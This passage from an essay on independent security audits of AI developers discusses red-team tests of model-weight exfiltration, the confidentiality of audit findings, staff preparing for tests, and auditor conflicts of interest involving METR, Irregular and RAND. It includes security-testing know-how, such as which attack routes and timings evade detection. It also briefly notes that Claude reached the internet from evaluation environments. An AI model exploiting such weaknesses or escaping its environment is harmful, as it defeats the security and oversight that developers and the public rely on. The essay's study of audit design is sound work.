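The calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the real attack, and both assumptions are optimistic. If a red team copies a file at full speed ten times from the same server, the alarm will probably sound every time or never, so ten tests provide little more information than one. The hypothetical assessor varied the speed, time and route for this reason. But the resulting detection rate applies only to that mix of attacks, and a real thief will choose the method that works. For example, the result of a fast-copying test is irrelevant if the thief copies only 100 gigabytes a day.

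Fifty-nine complete red-team operations would take years. A developer could test more often by giving the testers an account inside the cluster, so that each test consists only of copying the file. At one test a week, it would reach 59 in a little over a year. These tests would not measure whether staff notice a break-in, but they would measure the response to the copying fairly well, as long as the testers kept changing their methods.

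### Would the findings help a thief?

The invented assessor's report would be very useful to a thief, who would learn from it to attack on a Saturday night or through the management network. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the board, the relevant executives and in some cases regulators. The public would get a summary, and the auditor would state whether it is fair. Auditors could work on the developer's premises and computers, and the developer could divide the most sensitive information among several auditors. Without these precautions, a firm that assesses several developers could end up with a list of all their weaknesses, which a spy might want almost as much as the model weights.

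A summary can omit important information even if every sentence in it is true. In August 2026, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and the company considered a higher figure plausible. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. A summary of the invented assessment could similarly report that the developer "detected eight of ten simulated thefts" and leave out that it prevented a serious loss in only three.

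METR's agreement with Anthropic offers a partial remedy. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories that the two agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified, as Сизов reports. For theft tests, the public summary could give the number of tests, the kind of attacker and the share of the file lost in each, but leave out the routes and times of day, so that a thief would learn very little from it.

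### Preparing for the test

A developer that expects an assessment in March can put its best analysts on duty in March. Unannounced tests make this harder. The assessor could choose ten random dates in a year and tell only two people, then tell a different two the following year. If the developer responds by staffing every weekend properly, it is no longer cheating, because it would be equally ready for a real theft.

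Even when tests are unannounced, staff can learn their testers' habits, as they did at the federal agency that CISA tested. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to choose their own methods and to keep developers from seeing or influencing the tests. Rotating the red teams also helps, though each new team needs time to learn the systems.

Results can also go out of date. A developer that passes in June and moves to another neocloud in August has a new network, new contacts and perhaps no traffic records. The paper proposes that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the facts they depend on change. The hypothetical assessor could list those facts in the report: the cluster, the outbound cap, the on-call rota and the neocloud contract.

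### Who pays the assessor?

People who know how to assess an AI developer's security often sell that service to AI developers. In the disclosure statement of *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues state that several of the paper's recommendations, including auditing protocols for AI companies, could expand the market for Irregular's services. Two of the authors co-founded Irregular and own shares in it. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that produced the paper's rankings.

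The paper's main remedy for some authors' conflicts of interest was independent peer review through RAND. The reviewers had no financial interest in organisations that the recommendations might affect, and read the whole disclosure before starting. RAND asked them whether the design of the interviews, workshop or scoring could favour the authors with conflicts, and whether the evidence supported the recommendations.

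This is better than disclosure alone, because someone without a stake had to look for bias. But reviewers who spot a leading question in an interview can't go back and ask a neutral one. RAND also isn't entirely independent, since several of its researchers are authors. This kind of review would be harder to apply to a confidential audit, where few outsiders can see the evidence. A second firm could still repeat part of the work, for example by checking the times of three randomly chosen tests against the original logs.

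Brundage and colleagues suggest stricter rules for auditors. Lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and payment shouldn't depend on the result. No single client should provide so much of a firm's income that the firm can't afford to lose it. In financial auditing, regulators often become concerned when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's income, but a firm that specialises in the few frontier developers would struggle to stay below that. Auditors should also not judge work they helped to design. Before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million from auditing the company and $27 million from consulting for it. By the same rule, Irregular shouldn't assess Anthropic's safeguards for cybersecurity evaluations, since it supplied the environments from which Claude reached the internet.

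Social ties can also bias an assessor, as money can. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) concludes flatly that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also points out that Anthropic can revoke METR's access whenever it likes. The conclusion seems too strong, because METR went on to criticise Anthropic's wording in public. The point about access is harder to answer, and it would apply to any assessor who works by invitation.

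A different payer would help with both problems. Insurers lose money if they misjudge a risk, so they have a reason to assess it accurately. Alternatively, a regulator could collect a fee from every developer and assign the auditors itself. There is little evidence yet on how well either system would work. Insurers also aren't neutral about whether audits should become common. AVERI's funders include the AI Underwriting Company, as well as employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

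An assessor who tests how well a developer detects theft has less room to flatter the client than most auditors do, because the results are times and file sizes that someone else can check. The assessor could more easily please the client by choosing easy attacks. Until someone else pays for the assessment, the developer could keep paying but let an insurer or a regulator choose the ten attacks.
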